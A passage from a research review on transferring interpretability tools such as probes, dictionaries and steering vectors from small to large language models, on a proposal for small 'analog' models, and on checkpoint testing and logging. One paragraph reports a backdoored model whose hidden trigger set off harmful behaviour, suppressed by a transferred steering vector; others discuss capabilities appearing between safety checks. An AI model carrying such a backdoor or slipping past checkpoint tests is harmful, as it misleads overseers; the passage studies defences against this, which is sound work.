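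As a check, they fed activations from the lower layers of the small model into the upper layers of the large one. For GPT-2, the combined model had a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07. For Gemma, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). So the maps preserved a lot of information, but lost some that the large model's upper layers use.

- **Dictionaries** needed further training. A transferred dictionary can detect only features within the part of the large model's activation space that the map covers, which has no more dimensions than the small model. But it was a good starting point. On Pythia-160M, a dictionary that started this way needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one trained from scratch. This includes the cost of fitting the maps but assumes that the small model's dictionary already exists.
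- **Probes** worked better than chance on most of eight datasets without refitting. Refitting them on the transferred dictionary's features nearly matched the accuracy of using a dictionary trained on the large model.
- **Steering vectors** that made Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

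Chen and colleagues also compared how well different types of features transfer. They rewrote sentences, changing their meaning but keeping their structure, and called a feature structural if it stayed active across the versions. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. The remaining features, which depend more on meaning, tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific concepts. If so, the hardest features to transfer would include those that only the larger model has.

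In each of the three pairs, both models came from the same family, and the larger was at most about 4.5 times the size of the smaller.

### Can small models stand in for large ones?

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a policy that relies on this kind of transfer. Governments should, they argue, require developers of the most advanced models to release small "analog" versions. Each analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model and be trained partly to imitate it. Outside researchers would develop safety interventions on the analog, and developers would transfer them to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

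They give two reasons to expect interventions to transfer: models' internal representations become more similar as the models grow, and capabilities improve smoothly and predictably with size.

The evidence for convergence is mixed, since much of the apparent trend disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. Even if large models do converge, a small model may not resemble them. The stitching results are more relevant, but they support only the weaker claim that many features have a counterpart in a model of modestly different size.

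Smooth scaling is a claim about outputs, so it can't establish that features stay the same. Even if capabilities improve smoothly, the effect of an intervention on a large model depends on which features the model uses and what else it uses them for.

The proposal's distillation step might make the two models more alike, but it does not guarantee this. In work by Nielsen and colleagues, student models trained to classify birds matched their teacher's accuracy without learning its features.

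The better argument for the proposal is that direct transfer has worked. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues on a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. A small trained network transferred a steering vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion, where the vector cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

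The models compared in these experiments differ in size by a factor of about 3 to 8. The proposed analogs would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the models they stand in for, so the experiments don't test gaps that large. A small model may also lack the dangerous capability that researchers want to control, in which case there is no feature to find.

The strength of an intervention can also vary with the size of the model it comes from. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes transferring safety directions from language models to image generators. Directions from Qwen models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters worked about equally well. For Llama and Mistral, directions from the larger models preserved image quality better but blocked fewer unsafe images. Researchers could still develop interventions on small models, but they would need to test each intervention on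 the large model before relying on it.

### What a clean result at one checkpoint is worth

The same problem affects safety tests during training. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear after a small amount of extra training, testing intermediate checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the final model. Subject–verb agreement in Pythia is a harmless example. A test at step 512 would have found almost no ability in the models that Yao and colleagues studied, but they had nearly mastered agreement by step 2,000, just 1% of the training run later.

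This is a reason to test again rather than extrapolate from an earlier test. How much it matters depends on how often dangerous capabilities appear this quickly, which we can't determine from the harmless examples. More frequent tests shorten the time a new capability could go unnoticed, but the final model still needs its own test.

Internal measures might give earlier warning, as the probes for singular and plural nouns did in Pythia-6.9B. But He et al. found this early signal by going back over saved checkpoints, and it did not appear for every ability. Barez et al. point out that almost all evidence for early warning is similarly retrospective.

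Some methods can forecast a model's abilities, at least when the increase in training computation is small. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much sooner the ability appeared, and used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have it. The method requires knowing which ability to look for.

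### How often to save checkpoints

Researchers need several checkpoints within a change to tell whether it is abrupt. Early in training, spacing checkpoints at equal ratios is efficient because many early changes take up a similar share of a logarithmic axis. With four checkpoints per doubling of the step count, a 143,000-step run needs about 70 checkpoints. But the gaps near the end exceed 20,000 steps, and a loss spike can reorganise a circuit in far fewer steps.

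Saving checkpoints at short intervals throughout training takes a lot of storage. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, about four would fall within a change that lasts 1,000 steps, but the full run would require 572 checkpoints and 8 terabytes. Also saving the optimiser data needed to resume training would multiply this several times.

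Engineers can save storage by keeping a short rolling history of checkpoints. If they save one every 250 steps and keep only those from the most recent 5,000 steps, they store 20 checkpoints, or 280 gigabytes. If the loss spikes or an internal measure jumps, they can keep that window permanently. Otherwise, they delete all but a sparser permanent set of the older checkpoints as training continues.

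Outside researchers have to work with whatever checkpoints developers publish. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from every 1,000 steps of the first 36,000, but its 20 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B were about 70,000 steps apart, covering 1.4 million steps.

Activations take up much less space than weights. Saving one activation pattern of 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 fixed prompts takes 8 megabytes, about 1/1,700 the size of the checkpoint. If each prompt has 100 tokens, running them all takes about 1.7% of the computation of one Pythia training step, which processes 2 million tokens and uses about three times as much computation per token. Recording activations every 100 steps would add less than 0.02% to the computation used for training. The saved activations are enough to test frozen and refitted probes later, but ablation requires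 the weights.

### What to log and when to retest

The measures worth recording beside the loss differ widely in cost.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen and refitted probes | Whether a chosen feature has moved or gone | Labelled prompts |
| RankMe and the share of variance in the strongest directions | Broad changes in the representation | One pass over unlabelled prompts |
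| Unembedding applied to earlier layers | Whether the output layer could use a concept directly | The same pass, plus one multiplication per layer |
| Ablation | Whether behaviour depends on a feature | Saved weights and extra passes for every test |
| Crosscoder | New features that nobody specified | Separate encoder and decoder weights for every checkpoint |
| Local learning coefficient | Changes in the complexity of the solution | Many noisy training steps at every checkpoint |

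*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) introduced the unembedding measure, which needs no training. Across 24 concepts in five models, the measure's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. It is a promising check for features that are readable but hard to use, and it takes little compute. However, the paper compared concepts within finished models, which doesn't establish that the measure tracks changes during training.

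The local learning coefficient is the hardest of the compute-heavy measures to justify for routine logging. Versions that focus on individual attention heads also take a lot of compute, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated them only in toy models. A crosscoder is better suited to investigating a period later, after measures that need less compute have flagged it.

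Developers should retest every probe in use after any fine-tuning, since Duan found large drops in probe performance in nearly half of such cases. Loss spikes and planned changes to the data or learning rate are also good reasons to retest, because circuits in Pythia and OLMo-2 changed at those points. Quantization did much less damage, so a spot check may be enough after it. The model they release needs the full test, including ablation, whatever the earlier results were.

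Between these events, engineers can score the frozen probe each time they record activations, and refit it when its score falls by more than sampling noise would explain. With 200 examples of each class and an AUROC near 0.90, the standard error is about 0.016, so a drop of 0.05 should usually be distinguishable from noise. Checking the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate takes far more data, because 1% of 200 harmless examples is only two.

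Deciding in advance which results would lead to action also helps. Barez and colleagues propose setting an acceptable range for each measure before training. If a measure leaves its range, developers would change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test again. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale.
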